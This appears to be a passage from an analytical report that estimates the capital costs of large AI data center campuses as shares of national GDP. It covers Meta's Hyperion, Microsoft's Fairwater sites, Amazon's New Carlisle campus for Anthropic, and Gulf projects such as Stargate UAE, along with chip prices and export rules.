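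The builders of Abilene raised $15 billion for 824 megawatts of IT power, or about $18 billion per gigawatt, including a gas plant. Both figures are well above the $12 billion included in the standard rate. Colossus was much cheaper, but xAI started with existing buildings. For a new campus on open land, $12 billion looks low. Raising it to $16 billion would lift the standard rate from $38 billion to $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

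The venture's documents exclude the largest cost, the chips and servers, which Meta will buy itself. The rent covers only the buildings, and per gigawatt it is about a tenth of what OpenAI pays at Abilene, where the price includes the computers.

They don't cover the expansion either. Meta has named no financial partner for it, and Blue Owl's role is unclear. At the end of March 2026, all the servers and network equipment Meta owned had cost it $106 billion. The $200 billion of chips and related items for Hyperion would be nearly twice as much.

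It is less clear whether the $250 billion includes the power plants. Entergy will build them, and Louisiana Economic Development says Meta will pay the full cost of the infrastructure it needs over a 20-year service agreement. That would make the cost of the plants part of Meta's electricity bill rather than the site's capital cost. But WRKF says the new investment includes power infrastructure, and Meta describes the $50 billion as supporting the energy agreement, along with roads, water systems and job training, so the $250 billion may include some of the cost of the plants.

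### The cost per year

KPEL, a local radio station, and 李 both report that the whole campus will be finished in 2036, a date KPEL attributes to Meta. Both news reports appeared at the time of the July announcement and may have the same source. Quartz reports that no timeline exists for the full 5 gigawatts, so 2036 is the best available estimate but not a firm commitment.

| Construction period | Average spending per year | Share of US GDP |
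|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to the end of 2036 | $21 billion | 0.06% |
| December 2024 to the end of 2030 | $42 billion | 0.13% |

The second row assumes Meta finishes the entire campus by 2030, which nobody expects. Even then, yearly spending as a share of GDP would be less than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share and about a sixth of Apollo's.

Annual spending will vary around these averages because the chips arrive last. If Meta filled the first phase with computers within a single year, it would spend $42 billion to $65 billion on them, or 0.13 to 0.20 percent of GDP. The Next Web reports that Meta expected capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026 on all its projects, including Hyperion. That is about 0.4 percent of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's peak.

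A long construction period also makes it harder to treat the $250 billion as the price of one cluster. Chips installed in 2028 would be eight years old in 2036, and Meta would probably have replaced many of them before the last buildings opened. If the $250 billion includes replacements, the hardware in use at any one time will be worth less than that, and if it doesn't, Meta will have spent more than $250 billion by the time the campus is complete.

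The economy will also be larger by then. If US GDP grew by 4 percent a year in current dollars, it would reach about $49 trillion in 2036, and $250 billion would be 0.51 percent of that.

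## Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin

Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, started up in April 2026, while Hyperion was still under construction. Microsoft put its cost at $3.3 billion, or 0.01 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, puts the capital cost at $14.0 billion for 369 megawatts of IT power, or 0.042 percent of GDP. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 2,263 megawatts by May 2028 at a cost of $85.7 billion, or 0.26 percent. No other site in its database has a higher projected capacity.

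The difference between $3.3 billion and $14.0 billion is mostly the price of the chips. The $85.7 billion figure is much less certain, because two thirds of it would pay for buildings that Microsoft redesigned in October 2026 and hadn't started constructing.

### What the announced prices cover

Microsoft has enlarged the project several times. In 2023 it planned to spend $1 billion on a data center on 315 acres, according to WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network. By May 2024 the planned spending had risen to $3.3 billion. In September 2025, Microsoft committed in *Made in Wisconsin* to spend another $4 billion over three years on a second facility "of similar size and scale". In January 2026, the village board approved site plans for 15 more data centers on two new campuses to the north, which WPR described as worth more than $13 billion.

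| Part of the site | Microsoft's price | Share of US GDP | Epoch AI's estimate | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First facility | $3.3 billion | 0.010% | $14.0 billion | 0.042% |
| Second facility | $4 billion | 0.012% | $13.9 billion | 0.042% |
| Nine northern buildings | No separate price | – | $57.8 billion | 0.175% |
| Whole site | – | – | $85.7 billion | 0.259% |

The $3.3 billion can't include the computers. heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* reports that Microsoft planned to install hundreds of thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips. Even 200,000 would cost about $11 billion at the $56,000 per chip implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's rack price. Epoch AI's power estimate of 369 megawatts is enough for about 170,000 chips, worth $9.5 billion, if they draw as much power as the GB200 chips at Colossus 2.

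Microsoft's spending in Wisconsin supports the same conclusion. Microsoft (2026) estimates its local spending on data center construction at $4.7 billion from 2024 to 2028. If that money is for the same two facilities, only $2.6 billion of their $7.3 billion is left for everything from outside the state, including cooling and electrical equipment. Even if all of that went to chips, it would buy fewer than 50,000.

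The announced prices therefore make most sense as the cost of the buildings. If so, the first facility cost $8.9 million per megawatt and the second will cost $10.9 million, both below Epoch AI's standard rate of $12 million. The same comparison gave $16 million to $18 million at Abilene and Hyperion. Fairwater may have been cheaper partly because the land was ready for industry. The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive* says the village set up a special tax district in 2017 to finance land preparation along the interstate highway, where Foxconn also built. Microsoft may also have left some equipment out of its price. It says it is prepaying for the electrical infrastructure it will use, but doesn't say whether the $3.3 billion includes those payments.

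Using Microsoft's $3.3 billion instead of the standard construction cost lowers the estimate for the first facility only slightly, from $14.0 billion to $12.9 billion.

The site's power capacity matters more, and Microsoft hasn't published it. The regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. The two facilities Epoch AI counts would need only about 900 to 1,000 megawatts, including cooling, and Epoch acknowledges that the figures don't fully agree. A company may reserve more power than it uses at first, especially if it plans to expand, so MISO's higher figure is weak evidence of a higher cost.

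Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the first facility made Wisconsin home to "the world's most powerful supercomputer". By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 had two and a half times as much IT power that month. Smith was probably comparing Fairwater with a narrower group of machines, because Epoch AI rarely underestimates a site's power by that much.

### From $100 billion to $85.7 billion

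In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater would cost "upwards of $100B" and be complete by September 2027. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the site would have four buildings and 3.3 gigawatts of facility power by late 2027. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the site would cost about $99 billion, which is consistent with the earlier forecast.

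It is easy to conclude that the site stayed the same and the price per watt fell. Multiplying the new projection of 2.26 gigawatts by the old rate of $44 billion gives almost exactly $100 billion. But the old rate was per gigawatt of server power, not IT power. Converting the November projection with the usual factor of 1.14 gives:

$100 billion ÷ $44 billion per gigawatt × 1.14 ≈ 2.59 GW

With the old rate also converted, to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the reduction has two parts:

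Less power: (2.59 GW − 2.26 GW) × $38.6 billion ≈ $12.7 billion

Lower rate: 2.26 GW × ($38.6 billion − $38 billion) ≈ $1.4 billion

About nine tenths of the fall comes from smaller projected capacity. The rest may only reflect rounding in the rates. If the November estimate was well above $100 billion, the reduction in capacity was larger too.

Epoch AI revised its capacity estimate after Microsoft changed its plans for the land northwest of the first two facilities. Satellite images from May 2026 showed that crews had regraded the land for nine buildings instead of the original design. Epoch AI now estimates about 370 megawatts of IT power for each of the first two facilities and about 170 megawatts for each northern building.

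However, the new plan may not have lowered the total. In November, Epoch AI described each of the four buildings as using around a gigawatt. If they were equal in size, each had about 650 megawatts of IT power. The estimate for the two southern facilities would then have fallen by about 560 megawatts combined, while the estimate for the northern land rose by about 230. In that case, the total fell because Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the facilities already under construction, and the new plan offset part of the reduction. Epoch AI had warned in November that its power estimates for Fairwater were more speculative than those for other sites.

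The new northern estimate is at least consistent with the floor area. Microsoft said the first facility has 1.2 million square feet, which works out to about 310 watts per square foot. The nine-building plan had just over 5.2 million square feet, which works out to about 290.

The delay from September 2027 to May 2028 lowers annual spending but not the estimated total. Growing from $14.0 billion to $85.7 billion between April 2026 and May 2028 would require spending about $34 billion a year, or 0.10 percent of GDP. If the work lasted until February 2029, the average would be $25 billion a year, or 0.08 percent.

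### Changes since July 2026

Microsoft's dates suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI expects the second facility to open in February 2027, partly because a Microsoft spokesperson said in March 2025 that the first phase was "fully on track". But Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* gives an opening date of early 2028, and the village also gave 2028 in September 2026. Construction of the second phase paused in January 2025, according to Epoch AI, and crews were still laying foundations and putting up steel in June 2026.

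Part of the second facility could open sooner, since its main shell looked almost complete from above in May. Microsoft also finished the first facility ahead of its original late-2026 schedule. But if the second opens in 2028, the cost of the working site will stay at $14.0 billion throughout 2027 instead of doubling to $27.9 billion early that year.

The northern buildings are further behind. Microsoft reported only preliminary earthwork there in March. Epoch AI assumes construction will take two years from May 2026, but the first facility took 33 months from land clearing to operation. At that pace, the northern buildings would open around February 2029.

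In October Microsoft changed the plan again, replacing the nine buildings with seven and increasing the floor area from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*). The village's plan commission approved the change unanimously on October 14, and the village board expected to vote later that month. Microsoft said that the new design would let it build faster and that it had not reduced its ambition. It also said vertical construction was still to come.

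Floor area rose by 12 percent, even though the number of buildings fell by a fifth. Floor area is the better guide to power, although the 5.8 million square feet includes offices and guardhouses. If power rises in proportion to floor area, the northern buildings will have about 1,700 megawatts rather than 1,526.

The expected taxable value fell at the same time, from about $10 million to about $7.7 million per acre. A village spokesperson told Casey that planners had adopted a more conservative estimate of what the buildings might be worth, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the budget was cut. The village had made a similar kind of estimate before the first facility opened. In 2023 Microsoft guaranteed an assessed value of at least $1.4 billion by January 2028, and in September 2026 the village said the company's developments had already created more property value than their agreement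 required. The village's statement confirms that Microsoft has built something substantial, but it can't confirm the $14.0 billion, because most of that went into computers.

Epoch AI's projection also leaves out the northern campus along International Drive. TMJ4's *Racine County residents consider potential impact of proposed Microsoft expansion* lists six data centers there and nine along Durand Avenue, the other northern campus. The October change replaced the nine on Durand Avenue. If each of the six on International Drive had the same power as one of those original nine, they would add about a gigawatt.

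The table shows how these changes affect the cost. The first price column uses the standard $38 billion per gigawatt throughout. The second uses the Vera Rubin figure of $53 billion per gigawatt for the northern buildings, which Epoch AI expects to have about twice the computing capacity per megawatt of the first facility.

| Northern buildings | Whole site's IT power | Cost at the standard rate | Share of US GDP | Cost with newer chips | Share of US GDP |
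|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, as Epoch AI projected in July | 2.26 GW | $86 billion | 0.26% | $109 billion | 0.33% |
| Seven larger ones, as in the October plan | 2.44 GW | $93 billion | 0.28% | $118 billion | 0.36% |
| Those seven and the six on International Drive | 3.46 GW | $131 billion | 0.40% | $172 billion | 0.52% |

The second row best reflects what Microsoft now intends, and its cost with newer chips exceeds the November 2025 forecast of $100 billion. The third row is closer to an upper bound, because the village has approved only preliminary plans for the International Drive campus and its community development director expects the floor area to keep changing. Microsoft also plans a data center on about 240 acres in Kenosha, but that land is eight miles away, too far to count as part of this site under Epoch AI's usual rule.

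### The sister site near Atlanta

A second Fairwater site, in Fayetteville, Georgia, is already larger than the working part of the Wisconsin site. The developer QTS built it and leases it to Microsoft, which owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site has 636 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $24.1 billion, or 0.073 percent of GDP. Microsoft links the two sites by fiber. Together they had cost about $38 billion by mid-2026.

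Buildings 1 and 2 at the Atlanta site were running by October 2025, with 321 megawatts of power and a cost of $12.2 billion. Buildings 3 and 4 followed in June 2026. Epoch AI projects no further growth at the site. Two more buildings were under construction there in May, but Epoch AI didn't know whether Microsoft would use them.

Microsoft has never announced a price for this site, and it declined to tell The Wall Street Journal (2025) the cost or the power use. As a result, no low construction-only figure is in circulation, but there is also no company budget to compare with the $24.1 billion.

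The finished site provides a check on earlier forecasts. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected it to reach roughly one gigawatt of facility power in March 2026. It reached its full size three months later than that, with 636 megawatts of IT power, which corresponds to between 0.76 and 0.89 gigawatts of facility power. The forecast was therefore 12 to 31 percent too high, even though two buildings were already running and a third had most of its roof when it was made. Errors for the northern buildings in Wisconsin could easily be larger.

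The Atlanta site also took longer than the two years Epoch AI allows for those buildings. QTS began clearing land there in April 2023, 38 months before the last pair opened, and the entire site has less than half the power planned for the northern campus.

Because Microsoft is a tenant, it didn't have to raise the full $24.1 billion. At the standard rate, the servers and networking cost $16.5 billion, or 0.05 percent of GDP, and the land and buildings cost $7.6 billion. QTS and its investors presumably paid most of the $7.6 billion, which Microsoft repays through rent. In Wisconsin, Microsoft is paying for both the buildings and the chips.

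## Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana

Amazon owns the computers at its campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, and designed their AI chips. Anthropic uses the site for its Claude models. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, updated in October 2026, puts the capital cost at $39.3 billion, or 0.12 percent of US GDP, for 1,037 megawatts of IT power. In early November, New Carlisle was the only site above one gigawatt in an Epoch AI ranking, but later that month Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 above one gigawatt too.

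The standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt is based on Nvidia's prices. Amazon avoids those prices by using its own chips, so the site has probably cost less, perhaps $29 billion to $33 billion.

### Eighteen buildings, with fourteen to come

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Estimated capital cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | $15.1 billion | 0.046% |
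| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | $23.7 billion | 0.072% |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | $34.5 billion | 0.104% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | 0.119% |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 MW | $72.9 billion | 0.221% |

Multiplying 1,925 megawatts by the standard rate gives $73.2 billion, which matches the projection apart from rounding.

The opening dates are less certain than they look in the table. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building at this site starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. In June 2026, Buildings 17 and 18 had roofs, but crews were still installing generators and cooling equipment, so Epoch AI allowed another four months. If the two buildings weren't running by October, the working part of the site had 910 megawatts and cost $34.5 billion. The 2028 date is even less certain because Epoch AI counts 22 months from May 2026, when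 it says several foundations were visible, but in its June 3 entry it describes the same land as bare.

The power estimate is also uncertain, because Amazon cools its standard buildings with outside air and they have no obvious exterior fans for analysts to count. Epoch AI relies partly on chip numbers instead. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, roughly what seven buildings would hold. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips across all its sites. Epoch AI had estimated 714,000 at New Carlisle and 320,000 at a sister site in Mississippi for the end of 2025. Combined with analysts' estimates of how Amazon divides its chips among users, those numbers implied a total of 1.9 million. Amazon's figure is within the margin of error, but near the bottom, so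 New Carlisle may hold fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks and may have cost less.

Between October 2025 and October 2026, the site's estimated cost rose by $24.2 billion, or 0.07 percent of GDP. The increase is about an eighth of the roughly $200 billion that Amazon planned to invest company-wide in 2026.

New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's program to build sites for Anthropic. Amazon says Anthropic has committed to using up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium chips. At the standard rate, 5 gigawatts of IT power would cost $190 billion, or 0.57 percent of GDP. New Carlisle would supply less than 2 of those gigawatts.

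### What Amazon's $11 billion covers

Amazon and Indiana Governor Eric Holcomb announced the campus in April 2024 as an $11 billion investment, equal to 0.03 percent of GDP. Holcomb called it the largest capital investment announcement in the state's history, Quartz reported. The president of the county's board of commissioners said the campus would be built over the next decade, according to News From The States' *Amazon Web Services to build $11B Indiana data center campus*.

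The $11 billion is just over a quarter of the estimated cost of the buildings already running, so it can't include the computers. It looks low even for construction. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the finished campus at 30 buildings and 2.2 gigawatts, so $11 billion would be $5 billion per gigawatt. At the standard rate, land and buildings for 1,925 megawatts would cost about $23 billion.

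Amazon may have planned a smaller campus in 2024, since $11 billion is close to the $12.4 billion that the first 18 buildings would cost at the standard rate. Its buildings may also be cheaper than the standard rate assumes. Without the premium for liquid cooling, that rate would be roughly $1 billion per gigawatt lower. In November 2025 Amazon announced another $15 billion for 2.4 gigawatts of data centers elsewhere in northern Indiana, or $6.3 billion per gigawatt. The similar prices suggest that Amazon left the same things out of both announcements, most likely the servers and perhaps some of the electrical equipment.

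Amazon's statewide investment totals also suggest that it accounts for the computers separately. The company said in April 2024 that it had invested $21.5 billion in Indiana since 2010, and in November 2025 that it had invested $31.3 billion. The $9.8 billion increase includes warehouses and wages, yet it is less than the $15.1 billion that seven fully equipped buildings at New Carlisle would cost. This check is rough because either total could be a year or more out of date.

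The $15 billion is on top of the $11 billion and pays for other sites. Amazon also broke ground on a $7 billion campus in Wheatfield in November 2026, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus* (2026). Adding these sums to the cost of New Carlisle would count several campuses as one.

### What Amazon pays for its own chips

*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) puts Nvidia's typical gross margin at about 75 percent, so a customer pays about four times what the chip costs to make. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chips and, for most of the new Trainium3, buys the components directly. Outside design firms still do part of the work, but they earn much less than Broadcom does on the custom chips it helps design.

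SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. A Trainium2 performs about two thirds as many operations per second as an H100, so Amazon pays roughly $6,000 for the equivalent of one H100.

For the price of a whole site, the more useful comparison is the cost of the chips in one gigawatt. At New Carlisle:

714,000 chips ÷ 626 MW ≈ 1.14 million chips per gigawatt

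1.14 million × $4,000 ≈ $4.6 billion per gigawatt

Bernstein estimated that AI chips account for 39 percent of an Nvidia site's total cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). That is $14.8 billion of the standard $38 billion per gigawatt. Replacing it with $4.6 billion lowers the rate by 27 percent, to $27.8 billion per gigawatt, and New Carlisle's cost to $28.8 billion.

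The true saving is probably smaller. A gigawatt of Trainium2 contains about two and a half times as many chips as a gigawatt of the GB200s at Colossus 2, and every chip needs a network connection and a place on a circuit board. The $4,000 probably also leaves out the salaries of the engineers who designed the chip.

Bernstein's own estimate of the saving from custom chips is lower because it assumes the chips' suppliers still earn a margin of around 50 percent. The article puts the saving at 19 percent of a site's total cost, but also says the same money would buy nearly 19 percent more racks. These aren't equivalent, because buying 19 percent more racks for the same money saves 16 percent per rack. A 16 percent saving would put New Carlisle's cost at $33.0 billion, or 0.10 percent of GDP.

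Morgan Stanley's estimate is much more favorable to Amazon. Zafar reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI* that the bank thinks a gigawatt of Blackwell costs twice as much as a gigawatt of Trainium. Halving the standard rate gives $19 billion. Construction would account for $12 billion of that and the chips for another $4.6 billion, leaving $2.4 billion for networking, memory, processors and everything else in the servers. Bernstein puts networking alone at 13 percent of the cost of an Nvidia site, or $4.9 billion. Morgan Stanley's comparison makes more sense if it covers only the computing hardware, or if the bank starts from a much higher price for Blackwell. Halving only the hardware cost would put New Carlisle at $25.9 billion.

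*AWS, Nebius, & AI Data Center ROIC*, from In Practise, gives a former AWS executive's benchmark of about $30 billion per gigawatt, in a model where Trainium gradually replaces some Nvidia chips. If the benchmark is per gigawatt of IT power, New Carlisle would cost $31 billion. If it is per gigawatt of facility power, it matches Epoch AI's rate and shows no saving. The number deserves little weight because the executive is anonymous.

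### If the chips cost a third less

The effect of cheaper chips depends on how much of the site counts as "chips". The AI chips themselves are about 39 percent of the standard cost, while servers and networking together are 68 percent. For the October 2026 site, a one-third discount on the AI chips gives:

$39.3 billion − ⅓ × (39% × $39.3 billion) ≈ $34.2 billion

A one-third discount on all the servers and networking gives:

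$39.3 billion − ⅓ × (68% × $39.3 billion) ≈ $30.3 billion

| Assumption | Cost, October 2026 | Share of US GDP | Cost, 2028 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rate | $39.3 billion | 0.119% | $72.9 billion | 0.221% |
| AI chips cost a third less | $34.2 billion | 0.103% | $63.4 billion | 0.192% |
| All servers and networking cost a third less | $30.3 billion | 0.092% | $56.3 billion | 0.170% |

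Even the larger discount cuts the campus's price by less than a quarter, because the buildings cost the same whoever makes the chips. It lowers New Carlisle's cost as a share of GDP by less than 0.03 percentage points today and by about 0.05 points in 2028.

The 2028 costs depend on the price of Trainium3, which Epoch AI expects Amazon to install in the last 14 buildings. Amazon designs its own chips but is still exposed to rising memory prices. Each Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of fast memory, according to Patel and colleagues. If memory prices rise by $36 per gigabyte, as Bernstein expects, each chip will cost about $5,200 more, an increase larger than the estimated cost of an entire Trainium2. The new buildings would need roughly 700,000 chips, so the increase would add about $3.6 billion to the site's cost.

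### The price of computing at New Carlisle and Colossus 2

New Carlisle has the computing capacity of 818,000 H100s, so at the standard rate it costs about $48,000 per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, costs about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. The table uses Epoch AI's capacities for the largest sites and its update log for Lake Mariner, an Anthropic site with Google's chips.

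| Site | Chips | Cost at the standard rate | H100-equivalents | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon, mostly Trainium2 | $39.3 billion | 818,000 | $48,000 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia, several generations | $12.9 billion | 276,000 | $47,000 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia Blackwell | $47.3 billion | 1,475,000 | $32,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia Blackwell | $31.2 billion | 1,019,000 | $31,000 |
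| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | $8.0 billion | 293,000 | $27,000 |

At a flat rate, the last column measures how much computing the chips get from each watt, not what anyone paid for them. Colossus 2 gets 50 percent more computing per watt than New Carlisle, but this doesn't mean that Amazon overpays by 50 percent. The low figure for Lake Mariner shows that the problem is Trainium2's efficiency rather than custom chips in general.

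At the more likely total of $29 billion to $33 billion, New Carlisle would cost $35,000 to $40,000 per H100-equivalent, still 10 to 26 percent more than Colossus 2. To match Colossus 2 on that measure, the campus would have to cost $26.2 billion, which would mean Amazon paying about half the standard price for servers and networking. Of the estimates above, only Morgan Stanley's is low enough.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2026 that Trainium2 had about 30 percent better price-performance than comparable GPUs. That means paying 23 percent less for the same work. His claim fits a comparison with older Nvidia chips, but not with Blackwell. At $35,000 to $40,000, computing at New Carlisle is 14 to 25 percent cheaper than at Colossus 1.

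An H100-equivalent also measures only peak arithmetic speed. Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) say in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that Trainium has the best total cost per unit of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can answer users, as Bajarin (2026) notes in *Gigawattonomics*. A site that looks expensive per H100-equivalent may therefore be good value for running Claude, though less so for training it.

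Bajarin nevertheless thinks Nvidia's denser computing and broader software can earn back much of its price premium over current Trainium systems, particularly where power is scarce. With its present mix of chips, New Carlisle would need about 620 megawatts more IT power than Colossus 2 to provide the same computing capacity. At Bernstein's estimate of $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, the extra electricity would cost around $800 million a year.

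Trainium3 should narrow the gap, but estimates of how much differ. Epoch AI's projections for the last 14 buildings imply that the Blackwell chips at Abilene do only 18 percent more computing per watt than Trainium3, while Morgan Stanley's figures imply that Nvidia's GB300 does 2.4 times as much. Morgan Stanley may have used the rating Nvidia normally quotes, which assumes that the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, a shortcut called sparsity. That rating is double the speed that Epoch AI considers relevant to training. Halving it cuts the GB300's lead to 20 percent, close to Epoch AI's 18 percent.

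At the standard rate, the new buildings would cost about $36,000 per H100-equivalent. By 2028 their main competitors will be Vera Rubin sites, which could cost $53 billion per gigawatt. By Morgan Stanley's figures, Vera Rubin does only 13 percent more 8-bit computing per watt than the GB300, so these sites would cost around $38,000 per H100-equivalent, slightly more than the new buildings at New Carlisle. Nvidia would keep a large advantage in 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but suits some models. Vera Rubin is nearly three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, while Trainium3 runs at the same speed in both.

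## Gigawatt campuses in the Gulf states

New Carlisle's standard-rate cost is about 0.12 percent of US GDP. A campus of similar size in Abu Dhabi would cost about 6 percent of the GDP of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), because the US economy is more than fifty times as large as the UAE's.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents announced a 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners, and the first gigawatt is now called Stargate UAE. Saudi Arabia founded an AI company, Humain, in the same month and plans more than 6 gigawatts across the kingdom.

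### The cost as a share of Gulf GDP

In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put 2026 GDP at about $622 billion for the UAE and $1.39 trillion for Saudi Arabia. At the standard $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the UAE shares are:

200 MW: 0.2 × $38 billion = $7.6 billion; $7.6 billion ÷ $622 billion ≈ 1.2%

1 GW: 1 × $38 billion = $38 billion; $38 billion ÷ $622 billion ≈ 6.1%

5 GW: 5 × $38 billion = $190 billion; $190 billion ÷ $622 billion ≈ 31%

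| IT power | Capital cost | Share of UAE GDP | Share of Saudi GDP | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | $7.6 billion | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 GW | $38 billion | 6.1% | 2.7% | 0.11% |
| 5 GW | $190 billion | 31% | 14% | 0.57% |

The published price of Stargate UAE is lower. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives $30 billion for the gigawatt, or 4.8 percent of UAE GDP. That matches Epoch AI's rate for a gigawatt of facility power, so the price is most likely lower because the gigawatt includes cooling. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts cost $6 billion, just under 1 percent of GDP.

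The later phases could cost more per gigawatt. If the whole campus used Vera Rubin or similar chips at about $53 billion per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts would come to $265 billion, or 43 percent of GDP.

War has made the GDP figures less certain. In late 2025 the IMF expected the UAE economy to grow by 5.0 percent in 2026 (IMF, 2025). Iran then attacked its Gulf neighbors, and by November the forecast had fallen to 0.2 percent (TradeArabia, *UAE real GDP growth projected at 0.2% in 2026, says IMF*, 2026). The IMF expected the Middle East and North Africa to be the only region to shrink that year (Clowes, *The IMF cuts its 2026 growth forecasts across the Gulf*, 2026).

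These forecasts are for real growth, but the shares here use GDP in current dollars, which also depends on the price of oil. The IMF (2026) found in July that higher oil prices more than made up for lost exports in Saudi Arabia. Even if UAE GDP stayed at its 2025 level of about $601 billion, one gigawatt would cost 6.3 percent of it rather than 6.1 percent. The share depends much more on whether the gigawatt includes cooling.

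Even if G42 and its partners spread $38 billion of spending over three years, the cost would average 2.0 percent of UAE GDP a year, about two and a half times NASA's share of US GDP at the peak of Apollo.

### Stargate UAE and the war with Iran

Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and the partners expected the first 200 megawatts to come online in 2026. Six weeks before the end of that year, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described that capacity as due by year-end. The operating part of the campus may therefore have cost no measurable share of GDP so far, although the partners have already spent money on land, buildings and equipment.

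The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. None of this reporting describes damage to Stargate UAE.

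Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. The first phase would probably go ahead at its current site, with extra protection, while the rest would become a network of data centers across the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review.

If the sources are right, the 5 gigawatts will be the total capacity of a program rather than of a single site. Stargate UAE would then be the largest single cluster, costing 5 to 6 percent of UAE GDP, and the 31 percent figure would apply only to the whole program.

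Protection will also add to the price. Officials were considering drone and missile interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, and underground halls, with the most sensitive computers inside mountains. The $38 billion rate covers none of this, and Reuters couldn't determine how much the changes would cost. As an illustration, a 10 percent increase in the standard construction cost would add $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or 0.2 percent of UAE GDP. The defense budget would probably cover the interceptors, so the price of the site wouldn't include them.

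Electricity could also limit the later phases. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. A country has to generate most of the power for such a project at home, although it can import almost all the chips.

### Export licenses for the chips

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, so Gulf developers need its approval as well as money. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, lets certain buyers in the UAE receive these chips without a license. The eligible buyers are UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. All other buyers in the country, including most state-owned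 corporations, still need a license.

G42's exemption expires on April 6, 2027, unless G42 and Core42 become American companies by then or win a new approval. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. The exemption comfortably covers Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts if they open on time, but most of the remaining 800 will probably need chips that arrive after the deadline. OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no such deadline, so the partners could also keep building by having those two companies buy the hardware.

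An earlier agreement between the two governments reportedly allowed the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* gives those numbers and says the first batch arrived in May 2026. At the power per chip of the GB200s in Colossus 2, the quota works out as follows:

500,000 chips × 1.91 kW × 1.14 ≈ 1.1 GW of IT power a year

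G42's fifth of the annual chip quota would fill about 220 megawatts, close to the size of Stargate UAE's first phase. The full quota would fill roughly a gigawatt a year, so filling 5 gigawatts would take four to five years of imports. At $56,000 per chip, the price implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for Abilene, a year's quota would cost $28 billion, or 4.5 percent of UAE GDP.

Saudi Arabia doesn't have the UAE's new status. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

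### Humain's targets and its money

Humain has published more than one target for 2030. Hancock gives 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034, while Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives 3 gigawatts by 2030. It isn't clear whether Humain raised its target between September and November or the two figures measure different things.

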